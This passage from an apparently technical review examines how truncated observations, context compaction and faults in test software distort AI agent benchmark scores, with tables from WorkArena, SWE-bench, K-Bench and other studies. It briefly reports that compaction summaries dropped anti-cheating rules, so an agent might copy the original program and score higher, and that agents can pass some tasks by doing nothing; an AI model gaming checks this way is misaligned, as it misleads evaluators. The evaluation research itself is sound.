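Scoring a method by whether it keeps a smallest set of content whose removal causes failure can be misleading, because that set is not the same as everything an agent needs. Suppose a task asks for the total of ten amounts on a page. Hiding any one of them makes the answer wrong, so the set may contain just one amount. A method that kept that amount and dropped the other nine would still count as covering the case. If a page instead shows a price in two places, the agent fails only when both are hidden, so the set contains both. A method that keeps only one gets no credit,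 even though the agent could succeed.

Coverage is therefore better for ranking methods than for estimating a success rate, and Enomoto and colleagues use it for ranking. It also works only for methods that keep or delete parts of the page, not for summaries, which may state the needed fact in different words.

### Strong models gain from the full page and weak ones lose

*Read More, Think More* (Enomoto, Obara and colleagues, 2026), an earlier study by the same team, compared accessibility trees with full HTML on all 330 WorkArena L1 tasks. With GPT-5.1, the tree averaged about 6,700 input tokens per step and the HTML about 56,700. The team also varied the thinking budget, or how much a model may reason in writing before it acts.

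| Model (thinking budget) | Accessibility tree | Full HTML | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 (high) | 55.8% | 73.3% | +17.5 |
| GPT-5.1 (low) | 49.1% | 57.9% | +8.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.4% | 67.0% | +14.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (high) | 45.5% | 56.7% | +11.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (low) | 28.5% | 34.5% | +6.0 |
| o3-mini (high) | 39.7% | 32.1% | −7.6 |
| gpt-oss-120b (high) | 46.7% | 38.8% | −7.9 |
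| gpt-oss-20b (high) | 46.4% | 27.6% | −18.8 |
| gpt-oss-20b (low) | 20.0% | 18.2% | −1.8 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 18.2% | 3.6% | −14.6 |

The format can change how two models compare. Gpt-oss-20b and Gemini 2.5 Flash are practically tied with the tree at the high thinking budget, but Gemini leads by 29 points with HTML.

More thinking roughly doubled the gain from HTML for GPT-5.1 and Gemini. For gpt-oss-20b, more thinking raised the score by 26 points with the tree but by only 9 with HTML, so its loss from the longer HTML text grew.

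Part of the difference comes from the text's layout rather than its content. In the main comparison, the trees used indentation and the HTML used tags. When both used tags, GPT-5.1's gain fell to 13.3 points. When both used indentation, Gemini's gain fell to 2.7 points, which could be chance. The two gpt-oss models still did worse with HTML in either layout, by 11 to 32 points.

The gains came mostly from a few kinds of task. Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved about 39 more of the 60 filtering tasks with HTML than with the accessibility tree, which accounts for roughly four-fifths of its improvement. GPT-5.1 with a high thinking budget solved about 29 more filtering tasks and 22 more sorting tasks. The accessibility tree apparently leaves out something that helps with these tasks.

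This changes how to read Kerboua and colleagues' results, in which filtering and sorting tasks mostly failed however much of the page the agent saw. Every observation in that test came from an accessibility tree, so raising the cap could not have restored anything the tree had already left out. One of the Minimal Failure Sets shows what the tree might have left out. In a task about filtering incidents, the set contained only the "class" attribute of a drop-down list, which developers use mainly for styling and accessibility trees normally omit. When the pruning program removed this attribute, the agent clicked the wrong control, even though the attribute belonged to a different list from the one the agent had to use.

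GPT-4.1 may also have been too weak for these tasks. gpt-oss-120b solved only about six more filtering tasks with HTML, so having the information was not enough for every model.

### Why longer pages cause mistakes

In the WorkArena tests, an agent acts on an element by giving its identifier. When Enomoto and colleagues switched gpt-oss-20b from trees to HTML, it gave many more identifiers that did not exist on the page. The same happened to Gemini with a low thinking budget but not with a high one. GPT-5.1 made about as few of these errors with HTML as with trees.

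With HTML, all the models Enomoto and colleagues examined also tried less often to click on something that another element was covering. The HTML included styling that determines which element is on top, and the researchers think the stronger models used it, but they did not test this by removing the styling.

Kerboua and colleagues also found that a weaker model can benefit from a shorter text. Qwen3-235B scored 27.0% on WorkArena with the full tree and 38.2% when GPT-5-mini chose which lines to keep. But some of the gain may come from the skill of the model choosing the lines, since deciding which lines matter is part of solving the task. GPT-4.1-mini's selections raised Qwen3-235B's score to 33.9%, and GPT-4.1-mini scored 47.9% when it did the tasks itself with the full tree. On WebArena, shortening the tree made no difference to Qwen3-235B's score.

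Gaur and Lane (2026) argue more broadly, in *Signal-Driven Observation for Long-Horizon Web Agents*, that rereading a full page at every step damages an agent's reasoning whatever the model's ability. They propose that agents reread the page only after a change, such as a new address or a newly opened menu. This might well save a lot of tokens, but they report no experiment of their own and support their claim about reasoning with other people's results and an invented shopping example. The WorkArena scores count against the idea that the claim holds for every model, since GPT-5.1 did much better with about eight times as much text.

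### When a shorter observation helps

None of this conflicts with the Blackwell argument, which concerns the best possible agent and not real models, which long text can distract. For a real model, the earlier formula shows when shortening pays, if we leave out recovery and lucky guesses. Let $v$ again be the chance that the agent sees what it needs, here in the short version, and let $s_{\text{short}}$ be its success rate when it does. With the full text, its success rate is $s_{\text{full}}$. Shortening raises the score if

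$$v\, s_{\text{short}} > s_{\text{full}}, \quad \text{or equivalently} \quad v > \frac{s_{\text{full}}}{s_{\text{short}}}$$

A model distracted by long pages might succeed on 30% of tasks with the full text and 50% with a short version that contains what it needs. Shortening then helps if the short version is adequate in more than 60% of tasks. If the model's rates are 70% and 75%, the short version has to be adequate in more than 93% of tasks, and few of the methods above are likely to be that reliable.

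As models get better at ignoring irrelevant text, the two rates move closer together and shortening pages becomes harder to justify on accuracy alone. These experiments all used models older than the current best ones, which probably lose less accuracy on long pages. Cost and speed are still good reasons to shorten pages. The pruning program cut the time per step on WorkArena from 66 seconds to 30.

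### A window that the agent can move

A short view does less harm if the agent can move it. An early example is the file viewer that Yang, Jimenez and colleagues (2024), in *SWE-agent*, built for coding agents. It shows part of a file, states how many lines are above and below, and lets the agent scroll or jump to a particular line. They tried three window sizes with GPT-4 Turbo on 300 software issues:

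- With 30 lines, the agent solved 14.3%.
- With 100 lines, it solved 18.0%.
- With the whole file, it solved 12.7%.

The agent could always reach the hidden lines, so a small window made it take more actions but didn't deprive it of information. The difference between showing 100 lines and showing the whole file is only 16 issues, though, and distraction may not explain all of it. Each run had a $4 budget, which whole files use up faster, and when the money ran out, the harness submitted whatever edits the agent had made. GPT-4 Turbo is also so old that these results are weak evidence about the best window size for current models.

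Yang and colleagues also tried a search tool that showed one match at a time, with commands for the next and previous match. The agent solved 12.0% of the issues with it, compared with 15.7% with no special search tool and 18.0% with a tool that listed up to 50 matches at once. It tended to go through every match, which could use up its budget or its context window. The agents in Petrova and colleagues' logs did the opposite and never asked for a second chunk. One possible reason is that Yang and colleagues' agent had a simple "next" command in its list of tools, while the agents in the logs had to repeat their original request with a cursor.

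## What happens when earlier observations are dropped or the context fills up?

Many harnesses delete or shorten older observations during a long run, so an agent can lose a fact it has already read. In code repositories this usually does little harm, because the agent can open the file again. The loss can affect performance much more when the agent can't repeat an observation. If the context window fills up before the agent has finished, the run usually fails.

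### How an agent forgets which drawers it has searched

Suppose an agent is looking for a keychain in a bedroom with twelve closed drawers. It finds a pen in drawer 1 and moves on. By the time it has opened eight drawers, what it still knows about drawer 1 depends on how the harness treats old text:

- With a sliding window, the harness keeps the most recent turns and deletes the rest. (A turn is one action, with the reasoning before it and the observation after it.) The agent no longer knows that it opened drawer 1 and may open it again.
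- With observation masking, the harness replaces each old observation with a placeholder but keeps the agent's reasoning and actions. The agent can tell that it opened drawer 1 and went on looking, so the keychain wasn't there, but it has lost the pen.
- With summarising, a language model condenses the older turns into a short text. "No keychain in drawers 1 to 8" is enough to continue the search, but again the pen is gone.
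- If the harness removes nothing, the agent has the full record until the history outgrows the context window, and the run may end there.

A sliding window doesn't hurt an agent that opens the drawers in order, since it only needs the number of the last one, but an agent that opens them out of order needs the whole list. Suppose it picks at random among the drawers it doesn't remember opening, and remembers only the last five. Its first six looks are all at different drawers, so it has a one in two chance of finding the keychain in one of those six of the twelve drawers. After that, each look has a one in seven chance. The probability that it still hasn't found the keychain after twelve looks is $0.5 \times (6/7)^6$, or about 20%. With a full memory, it would always have found it by then.

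The agent saw the dropped observation earlier and could have made a note of it, which is impossible with text the harness cut before delivery. If the agent wrote "pen in drawer 1" in its reasoning, that note remains after the observation is masked. But it is hard to know what to note. *KVMem* (2026) makes the same point about summaries, where the model has to choose what to keep before it knows what later steps will need.

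A summary can also introduce an error. If it lists drawer 9 as searched when the agent never opened it, the agent has no reason to look there. *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) notes that later steps treat whatever is in the summary as true and the next summary builds on it. Even so, summarising is the default in Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI, according to *Trained Agentic Context Management* (2026).

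### Masking and summarising in code repositories

Lindenbauer, Slinko and colleagues (2025), in *The Complexity Trap*, compared masking and summarising with keeping the whole history. They ran SWE-agent on the 500 issues of SWE-bench Verified, with a limit of 250 turns. Masking kept the ten most recent observations. When summarising, a model condensed 21 turns at a time and left the latest ten unchanged. The table gives the share of issues solved and the average cost per issue.

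| Model | Whole history | Masking | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 17.0%, $1.12 | 15.0%, $0.55 | 16.0%, $0.50 |
| Qwen3-32B (thinking) | 23.0%, $0.51 | 24.6%, $0.46 | 24.8%, $0.51 |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 53.4%, $1.29 | 54.8%, $0.61 | 53.8%, $0.64 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 32.8%, $0.41 | 35.6%, $0.18 | 36.0%, $0.24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (thinking) | 40.4%, $0.56 | 36.4%, $0.24 | 31.4%, $0.25 |

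Masking and summarization both cut costs by 42% to 57% in four of the five configurations. The exception was Qwen3-32B with thinking, whose runs were short and left little to remove. Summaries were no better than masking overall, although they require extra model calls. They also seem to make agents run longer. Gemini 2.5 Flash without thinking took 52 turns on average with summaries and 44 with masking, perhaps because a summary hides signs that an attempt is failing.

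In the last row, the solve rate of Gemini with thinking fell by 4.0 points under masking (95% interval 0.2 to 7.8) and by 9.0 points under summaries (5.2 to 13.0). No change in the first four rows exceeds 3.2 points. Lindenbauer and colleagues conclude that neither method significantly lowers the solve rate, but this is true only of the first four rows.

This also changes how the two Gemini configurations compare. Thinking raised the score by 7.6 points with the whole history and by less than one point with masking. With summaries, the thinking version scored 4.6 points lower than the version without thinking. That 4.6-point gap could be due to chance, but the swing of about 12 points between the whole history and summaries is too large to be. An evaluator who tested only with summaries might conclude that thinking doesn't help Gemini fix bugs.

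The results also depend on the size of the window. Lindenbauer and colleagues picked ten turns because it worked best in a trial on 150 of the same issues. When they reused that setting in OpenHands, on 50 issues with Gemini 2.5 Flash, masking solved 30%, compared with 40% for the whole history and 42% for summaries. Masking caught up with summaries after they tuned the window for OpenHands and tested a length of 58 turns. They suspect OpenHands needs a longer window because it keeps failed attempts in the history, while SWE-agent removes some of them, so ten turns of OpenHands contain less useful information.

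### Why forgetting is cheap when the work is on disk

In Lindenbauer and colleagues' trials, observations made up about 84% of the text in an average SWE-agent turn, so masking removes most of an old turn. But an agent that loses the contents of a file can read it again, and its edits are still in the repository, so the recovery rate $r$ in the earlier formula is close to one. Each recovery takes a turn or two out of 250.

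Tests with newer models and longer tasks support this explanation. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) varied the threshold at which the coding harness OpenCode replaced the accumulated history with a summary, from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens. The tasks included replicating research papers and rebuilding command-line programs from scratch. The threshold made no measurable difference for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. GPT-5.3-Codex, an older model, scored 0.38 on paper replication at the lowest threshold and about 0.60 at thresholds of 260,000 tokens and above. Each of these averages covers at most six runs, from two attempts at each of three papers.

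The agents did lose information that was nowhere on disk. In the program-rebuilding tasks, the prompt contained three rules against cheating: no copying the original program, no internet access, and no implementation derived from the original. On average, about one of the three was missing from the first summary and about two from the tenth. Salle and colleagues also found that in real sessions between users and coding agents, summaries omitted instructions about how to work and what to leave alone around six times as often as descriptions of what to build.

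A score based on passing tests can't reveal this loss. An agent that has lost the instruction not to copy the original could even score higher. Lindenbauer and colleagues kept the original task prompt in their agents' context throughout, so their results don't show what happens when instructions are lost.

Saving the full history to a file, with a pointer to it in the summary, didn't raise scores either. GPT-5.3-Codex's score on paper replication fell from 0.38 to about 0.24. Agents often leave saved output unread, as the geochemistry test showed, but we can't tell from Salle and colleagues' scores alone whether that happened here.

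Many observations outside a repository can't be repeated. A test may fail in a revealing way once in fifty runs, or a website may display a confirmation number only once. The agent may also erase the information, for example by overwriting a setting whose old value it later needs to restore. If the harness then drops the observation and the agent made no note of it, $r$ is zero.

In ALFWorld, the agent can walk back to a drawer and look again, but each repeat uses up some of its 50 steps. Masking may also save less there, because the observations are much shorter. Lindenbauer and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to such environments.

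### Earlier pages help web agents, at least in short tasks

A web agent can usually reopen a page, but it still benefits from seeing what it has already done. Enomoto and colleagues tested this on the same 330 WorkArena tasks they used to compare page formats. The agents read accessibility trees and received no earlier observations, the last four, or the last nine. In another version, they received only the changes between pages for the last nine steps.

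| Model (thinking budget) | None | Last 4 | Last 9 | Last 9, changes only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 (high) | 55.8% | 58.8% | 58.8% | 58.8% |
| GPT-5.1 (low) | 49.1% | 53.0% | 50.9% | 53.3% |
| o3-mini (high) | 39.7% | 43.0% | 43.3% | 46.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (high) | 45.5% | 48.2% | 50.0% | 48.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (low) | 28.5% | 39.4% | 39.4% | 33.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b (high) | 46.7% | 49.1% | 48.5% | 46.4% |
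| gpt-oss-120b (low) | 33.6% | 37.6% | 40.0% | 39.1% |
| gpt-oss-20b (high) | 46.4% | 46.7% | 48.8% | 49.1% |
| gpt-oss-20b (low) | 20.0% | 23.9% | 23.9% | 24.2% |

Most of the individual gains are small enough to be chance, but every configuration improved with four earlier observations and with nine. The average gains were 3.8 and 4.3 points. Sending only the changes raised performance by 3.7 points with about a third of the text.

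Agents with more history tended to repeat their previous action less often, especially when they had limited space for reasoning. An agent that can't see that it has already clicked a button may well click it again.

These tasks end after 15 steps, so even at the last step, an agent that keeps nine earlier observations is missing only five. The results therefore can't show what happens in a run of 200 steps, where the same agent would be missing 190 by the end.

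### Facts that are present but hard to find

Keeping an observation in the context doesn't guarantee that the model can use it. *AgentLongBench* (Fang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested recall from long records of a game in which a simulated player tries to identify a hidden Pokémon. In each round, the player looks up candidates with a search tool and guesses one, and the environment returns a comparison of each attribute of the guess with the target. The model under test only reads the finished record and answers questions about it.

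The records came in two formats of similar total length. In one, the tool returned only the candidates that matched every attribute, so the record had many rounds, sometimes hundreds. In the other, the tool returned a full list for each attribute, so there were fewer rounds with much longer outputs. The table gives GPT-4.1's accuracy with 128,000 tokens of context and, in brackets, the average number of tokens the model must go through to gather the evidence for one question.

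| Format of the record | Answer in the environment's replies | Answer in the tool's outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Short tool outputs, many rounds | 47.3% (2,044) | 36.0% (3,041) |
| Long tool outputs, fewer rounds | 68.2% (536) | 25.3% (11,440) |

Although these records were complete, GPT-4.1 answered only a quarter of the questions about long tool outputs correctly. Part of the 43-point gap in the bottom row may arise because finding duplicates in a list is a different task from counting the environment's replies. Comparing results within each column avoids most of this problem. Longer tool outputs made the facts inside them harder to recall, and the environment's replies were easier to recall when there were fewer rounds.

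Fang and colleagues also tried four systems that store the history outside the context and retrieve parts of it, all with Qwen3-30B. One had a slight lead at 32,000 tokens, but at most lengths the model did better when it read the whole record. They attribute this to the fact that every reply in the game is a clue, so losing any of them can break the deduction. The model also can't replay a round to recover a lost clue, whereas it could reread a file in a code repository.

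GPT-4.1 is an old model, and newer ones would probably score higher. Grok-4.1 already stayed above 50% on average with records of two million tokens.

### When the run ends at a limit

*K-Bench* (Brueckner, Patel and colleagues, 2026) took 178 requests that scientists had sent to a commercial research agent and ran each with nine models in the same harness. Three language models judged the results. A run was a "majority success" if at least two of them rated it as leaving the scientist no need for follow-up.

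Of the 1,602 runs, 258 (16.1%) had truncated transcripts. None of the truncated runs was a majority success, compared with 47.8% of the other runs. Of these truncated runs, 224 ended with the stop reason "length", which Brueckner and colleagues interpret as a full context window. Another 14 ended in an error and 10 in the middle of a tool call.

A run can be truncated even when no observation is. The agent may read every file and search result in full and then have no room left in its context to write its answer. Raising the cap on tool output would not help such an agent and could fill its context sooner.

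| Model | Advertised window (tokens) | Truncated runs | Majority success |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1,050,000 | 0.0% | 71% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1,000,000 | 3.9% | 75% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1,050,000 | 1.7% | 60% |
| Kimi K3 | 1,048,576 | 2.8% | 52% |
| Grok 4.5 | 500,000 | 11.2% | 46% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 1,048,576 | 0.0% | 25% |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 1,048,576 | 52.8% | 17% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 262,144 | 7.9% | 6% |
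| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 512,288 | 64.6% | 9% |

### Weak agents or small budgets?

One reading of these results, which Brueckner and colleagues favour, is that managing the context is part of the agent's job, so truncation counts as a failure. All nine models had the same harness and tools, and a scientist whose run stops halfway gets little or nothing from it. The size of the window doesn't explain which models ran out of space. Muse and Gemini Flash have windows of the same size, but more than half of Muse's runs were truncated and none of Gemini Flash's were. Gemma has the smallest window and was truncated less often than Grok. Muse often wasted its space. 26% of its tool calls failed, and the judges noted long loops of nearly identical failing commands in 30.5% of their assessments of it, compared with 5.1% across all models.

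The low scores at the bottom of the table may instead partly reflect context budgets. No truncated run succeeded, so the success rate among finished runs can be calculated from the table, and it is about 36% for Muse and 25% for Nemotron. Gemini finished every run and succeeded in 25%, so on this measure Muse moves ahead of Gemini and Nemotron ties with it. But this comparison favors Muse and Nemotron, which ran out of context, because the runs they finished were probably on easier requests. Nemotron's average score out of 10, for example, was 3.4 points lower on the longest quarter of requests than on the shortest quarter.

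The context window also may not have been the limit in every truncated run. Half of Nemotron's runs had seven turns or fewer, so at least 26 of its 115 truncated runs were that short. Filling its window in seven turns would take about 73,000 tokens per turn. Large attachments could do that, but many model services also return "length" when a single answer reaches its maximum length. If that happened in some of these runs, a higher answer limit might have prevented the truncation without any change to the window.

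Both readings are probably partly true, to degrees that differ by model. Muse's failed commands are a weakness of the model in this harness, but its results on the runs it finished suggest that it could do considerably better in one that condensed old output. Rerunning its 94 truncated requests in such a harness would show how much better.

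## How can evaluators tell missing information from missing ability?

Evaluators can tell missing information from missing ability by checking whether the agent received the fact it needed, then rerunning the task with nothing cut. Good logs can often explain a single failed run. To measure how much truncation lowers a score, evaluators have to run many tasks with and without truncation and look separately at the tasks where the harness had something to cut.

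### One failed run, step by step

Suppose an agent plays the remote-control game from ALFWorld with its list of places cut from 31 to 15 without notice. It moves the remote control from the sofa to the armchair in four actions, then checks the two side tables on its list and opens all eleven drawers in 24 more. With nowhere new to look, it rechecks the same drawers until it reaches the 50-step limit and fails.

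An evaluator could diagnose this failure in six steps:

1. Log the length of every observation before and after the harness shortens it. Here the environment returned 31 places and the harness delivered 15. Every later observation arrived whole.
2. Mark each cut in the log, with the text it removed and whether the agent saw a notice. Here the harness removed entries 16 to 31 and gave no notice. The mark should appear only in the evaluator's log, because showing it to the agent would change the test.
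3. Check whether the needed fact reached the agent before the decisive action, meaning the last point at which the fact could still have changed the result. The agent needed the name "sidetable 2", which appears nowhere in the text it received. Fetching the second remote control takes four actions, so the name had to arrive by the end of action 46.
4. Check whether a recovery action existed. No command brings back the missing names. The command "go to sidetable 2" would have worked, but only if the agent had guessed the name.
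5. Replay the same step with the full observation. The evaluator restarts the game at the opening text, runs it ten times with all 31 places and ten times with 15, and compares the results. If the agent wins eight games with the full list and none with the short one, the cut almost certainly caused the failure.
6. Rerun a sample of tasks under both conditions, including tasks the agent solved, to see how much the cut matters for the whole benchmark.

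The findings suggest different causes:

| What the log and replays show | Likely cause of the failure |
|---|---|
| The agent had the fact in its context when it needed it | Ability to do the task |
| The agent received the fact, but the harness dropped it too early | Memory, or the harness's handling of old text |
| The agent never received the fact but could have retrieved it | Recovery skill |
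| The agent could not get the fact, and succeeds with the full observation | Missing information |
| The agent could not get the fact, and also fails with the full observation | Missing information and missing ability, or a task too hard for this agent |

Liu and colleagues sorted failures in a similar way when they tested exploration in indoor scenes. Claude Haiku 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 lost points mainly on questions whose evidence they never found. GPT-6.1 Terra lost most on questions whose evidence it had seen but no longer had in context. It declined to answer 71.1% of those questions and scored 89.3% on the rest, so it usually detected that the evidence was missing and rarely answered wrongly. In a separate test, it correctly located 91.4% of the objects still in its context but only 14.6% of those that had dropped out.

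Step 3 is easy in ALFWorld because the simulator's state includes every object's location. In a code repository, the evaluator can take the needed facts from the reference fix, and for a web page, they can come from a coverage analysis. But searching the delivered text for one string isn't always enough. Computing a total requires every row of a table, and some facts can be replaced by others. The agent that diagnosed Linux faults, for example, found the right process through a different table.

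In step 5, the replay should start where the observation was cut, not near the end of the run. By action 28, the history may include the agent's own claims that it has searched everywhere, which could mislead it even after it sees the full list. If the agent fails with the full list, evaluators should also check how it searched. A complete search takes more than 50 steps, so an agent can still run out of steps by leaving sidetable 2 until last, which is a failure of search.

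### Unseen faults in the test software

In *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, Liu (2026; a different Liu from the exploration study's lead author) audits two public leaderboards, HAL and τ²-bench, and shows why evaluators should check the logs and the replay software before relying on them. None of the faults is a truncated observation, but they show that hidden problems in test software can reorder agents while every score looks normal.

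The clearest case is a customer-service test in which agents change airline reservations. In HAL's published results, a general-purpose agent trailed one built for this test by 13 points, averaged over nine models. The grader ran only if an episode ended in certain ways, such as with a stop signal from the simulated customer, and the software recorded ungraded episodes as failures. The general-purpose agent often sent a closing message and quit, so the grader scored only 51% of its episodes, compared with 98% for the other agent.

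When Liu graded the missing episodes, the general-purpose agent's accuracy rose from 30% to 43% and the gap closed. Much of the gain came from tasks where the correct outcome was an unchanged database, which an agent can achieve by doing nothing. On tasks that required a change, accuracy rose only from 28% to 33%. Of the 351 pairs among the 27 archived runs, 48 changed order, but the order of the two agents changed for only one of the nine models.

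In 68% of HAL's 2,334 airline records, the list of the agent's actions also included actions that the grader performed while checking the answer. In 58 of those records, the agent had made no tool calls, but the list contained the complete correct sequence of actions. An evaluator checking such a record for recovery actions could credit the agent with a search it never made, so the log has to state who performed each action.

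The other fault was in the τ²-bench command that replays and regrades saved runs. For four files, the command failed to recognize the type of agent and rebuilt the environment without the simulated user's tools. It printed warnings but kept running, and the scores fell by 59 to 82 points. An evaluator who wants to test a cut by replaying runs should first replay them with the cut still in place and check that the results match the originals.

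### Comparing the same tasks under both conditions

If evaluators rerun only the failed tasks with full observations, the number the agent now solves will exaggerate the effect of truncation. An agent that solves certain tasks half the time will solve about half of its failures among them on a second attempt, even if nothing has changed. The sample therefore needs to include successes as well as failures, with fresh runs under both truncated and full observations.

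Each task should appear in both conditions, so that differences in difficulty between tasks largely cancel out. Suppose an evaluator runs 200 tasks once with full observations and once with a cap, and 20 of them produce an observation longer than the cap:

| | Tasks | Solved, full | Solved, capped | Solved only with full | Solved only with cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observation exceeds the cap | 20 | 14 | 5 | 10 | 1 |
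| No observation exceeds the cap | 180 | 108 | 108 | 15 | 15 |
| All tasks | 200 | 122 (61.0%) | 113 (56.5%) | 25 | 16 |

In the 20 tasks where the cap could matter, it lowers the score by 45 points (95% interval roughly 19 to 71). An exact test comparing the ten tasks solved only with full observations to the one solved only with the cap gives $p \approx 0.012$. Over all tasks, the cap lowers the score by 4.5 points, with a 95% interval from a loss of 10.7 to a gain of 1.7, so an evaluator who looked only at the overall score might reasonably conclude that the cap makes no clear difference.

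The average hides this because most tasks dilute it. If a share $q$ of tasks exceeds the cap and the cap lowers the score on them by $d$, the expected overall loss is

$$q \times d = 0.10 \times 45 = 4.5 \text{ points}$$

The other 180 tasks have no real effect to detect, but they add random variation, since 30 of them changed result by chance. For an 80% chance of detecting the 4.5-point average loss, the evaluator would need nearly 800 tasks, whereas about 20 tasks that exceed the cap would be enough to detect the 45-point loss. Pairing the runs also helps, because treating the two sets as unrelated samples would raise the margin of error on the overall difference from 6.2 points to 9.6.

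The unaffected tasks are still useful as a check. They are the same in both conditions, so a clear difference in their results would mean that something else changed, such as the model version or server load.

Evaluators should group each pair of runs by whether either run produced at least one observation longer than the cap. The two conditions are identical until the first such observation, so the cap can't influence whether a run reaches one. Grouping by the number of long observations works poorly, because an agent that has lost a fact may search more and hit the cap again. Evaluators also have to log observation lengths in the full condition, where the harness cuts nothing.

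Within each group, evaluators have to compare full and capped runs of the same tasks. Comparing tasks whose observations exceed the cap with tasks whose observations don't would confuse the effect of the cut with the difficulty of tasks that have long observations.

In Arjmandi's main experiment, which compared whole harnesses, the average score obscured opposite results on two kinds of task. With Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's own harness scored 1.25 points lower than deepagents over all 80 tasks. It scored 9.0 points lower on the 61 repository tasks but 23.7 points higher on the 19 contest problems. Arjmandi chose this split after seeing the results and presents it as a pattern for a new experiment to confirm. An evaluator who tests a cap can avoid this limitation by choosing the task groups in advance.

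Arjmandi also calculated uncertainty by resampling whole tasks rather than single runs. This matters when each task has several runs, because repeated runs of one task tend to give the same result, so they provide less information than runs of different tasks.

### A cap that may never have applied

The same study contains a warning about skipping step 1. In the follow-up, Arjmandi lowered deepagents' cap from 100,000 to 30,000 bytes to see whether this would change cost or results. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 each attempted the 12 repository tasks once.

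The logs kept only a preview of each tool result, up to 2,000 characters long. Arjmandi found the same limit in all 2,664 results examined from the follow-up and all 5,325 from the main runs. A result of 3,000 characters and one of 90,000 would look alike there, so nobody can tell whether any output reached the lower cap. If none did, both conditions were the same test, and the follow-up contains no information about truncation.

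An August 2026 version of the paper concluded that truncation did not explain the harnesses' cost difference, because cost, token use and the share of input read from a cache had stayed the same. The figure for the cached share was wrong because the software had counted some tokens twice. The September revision calls the follow-up inconclusive. The data are consistent with a cost change anywhere from a 19% fall to a 6% rise for Opus, and from a 20% fall to a 53% rise for GPT-5.5. The follow-up was also run on a different day, with eight runs at a time instead of twelve.

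Better logs would have shown whether the cap applied, but probably not how it affected performance. Even if outputs in two of the 12 tasks had exceeded the cap and the agent had failed both tasks as a result, an exact test would give only $p = 0.5$. It would have been better to use the raw output lengths from the main runs to find tasks with long outputs, then repeat those tasks many times.

### Graders can also miss evidence

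Some benchmarks use a language model to decide whether an agent succeeded, and a truncated record can mislead this grader too. *AJ-Bench* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested such graders on 516 recorded runs. Its grader can use tools to check the result, and in the office tasks it works in a live copy of the computer as the agent left it.

The instructions for these office tasks warn the grader that the accessibility tree may be truncated. A truncated tree contains a warning marker and only the first part of the content. The instructions tell the grader to assume nothing about the rest and to look for it in the live environment or in an earlier step of the run. They also tell it to check every sheet, tab or slide where the target might be before failing a run. Shi and colleagues do not measure how often the trees were truncated or how many verdicts the warning about truncation changed.

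Shi and colleagues show that access to evidence matters in general. They scored graders by F1, which combines the share of accepted runs that were truly successful with the share of successful runs that the grader accepted. With tools, GPT-5-mini's F1 rose from 59.0 to 72.4 and DeepSeek-V3.2's from 64.5 to 77.3. But most of DeepSeek's remaining mistakes came from misreading tool output or reasoning badly from correct evidence, and relatively few came from failing to look for evidence.

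A marker doesn't help if the text is lost in some other way. In the web-search tasks, for example, the grader reads summaries of long pages, and a summary can omit the one sentence that would settle the question.

A grader working from a truncated transcript may reject a successful run if the cut hides a required change, or accept a failed run if it hides an unwanted one. ALFWorld avoids these errors because its own code checks the simulator's state. In the remote-control run, the shortened transcript shows the agent searching every place on its list, so a language model grading from that transcript might conclude that the second remote control didn't exist.

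Evaluators can test a grader by giving it the same finished runs twice, once with full evidence and once with truncated evidence, and counting how many verdicts change. This takes little compute because the agent doesn't have to run again.

### How to score affected runs

Once evaluators know which runs a cut affected, they must decide how to count those runs. In the 200-task example with the cap, the agent solved 5 of the 20 affected tasks and 108 of the other 180. Its score with full observations was 61.0%.

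| Rule | Reported score | Main bias |
|---|---|---|
| Keep every result as it is | 56.5% | Mixes ability with the effect of the cut |
| Count all affected runs as failures | 54.0% | Too low, and gives no credit for recovery |
| Exclude affected runs | 60.0% | Too high if the affected tasks are harder than the rest |
| Report the two groups separately | 60.0% and 25.0% | Little bias within each group, but the smaller one is noisy |
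| Withhold the agent's rank | None | Removes the most affected agents from the comparison |

Counting affected runs as failures makes sense if they leave the user with nothing, but an interrupted run may already have produced the right answer. In Arjmandi's experiment, 81 graded runs reached a 20-minute time limit, and 22 of them had already produced a correct patch. Eleven of those 22 came from Opus in deepagents. Counting them as failures would lower that pairing's score from 50.0% to 43.1%, putting it more than five points behind Anthropic's own harness, at 48.8%, instead of just ahead. This example involves a time limit, but the choice of scoring rule matters in the same way when observations are truncated.

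Excluding affected runs gives nearly the right score in the example, but only because the agent could solve most of those tasks with full observations. If it could solve only 4 of the 20, its full score would be 56.0%, while exclusion would still give 60.0%. This could happen in practice, since WorkArena's filtering and sorting tasks have long pages and low scores. Agents also reach the cap on different tasks, so evaluators who exclude a task for one agent should exclude it for all. Otherwise, they are comparing agents on different tests.

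Liu and colleagues excluded seven episodes from their main results because no route could reach all the evidence in time, and reported them separately. On these episodes, the six proprietary models scored 25% to 59% when they explored for themselves and 56% to 94% when they received the images from the shortest sufficient route. The higher scores with those images show that the questions were answerable, so the low scores came largely from missing evidence. The seven episodes contain only 32 questions, too few to rank the models.

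They withheld ranks for a different problem, in which the model's own replies were cut off or its context overflowed. If this affected more than 15% of a model's responses in one setting, they marked the score and left it out of the ranking. The rule applied to Qwen3.5-4B and Qwen3.5-9B in most settings, and to Gemma-4-31B when it explored on its own, because 29.5% of its episodes overflowed. The same threshold would remove Muse and Nemotron from K-Bench's ranking.

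An evaluator could apply this rule to cut observations, but any fixed threshold is somewhat arbitrary. Liu and colleagues counted cut replies as unanswered if they made up less than 15% of a model's replies. A model with 14% of its replies cut therefore kept its rank, although the cuts could have lowered its score by up to about 14 points if all replies carried equal weight. At 16%, a model got no rank, even if its lead was too large for the cuts to change its position.

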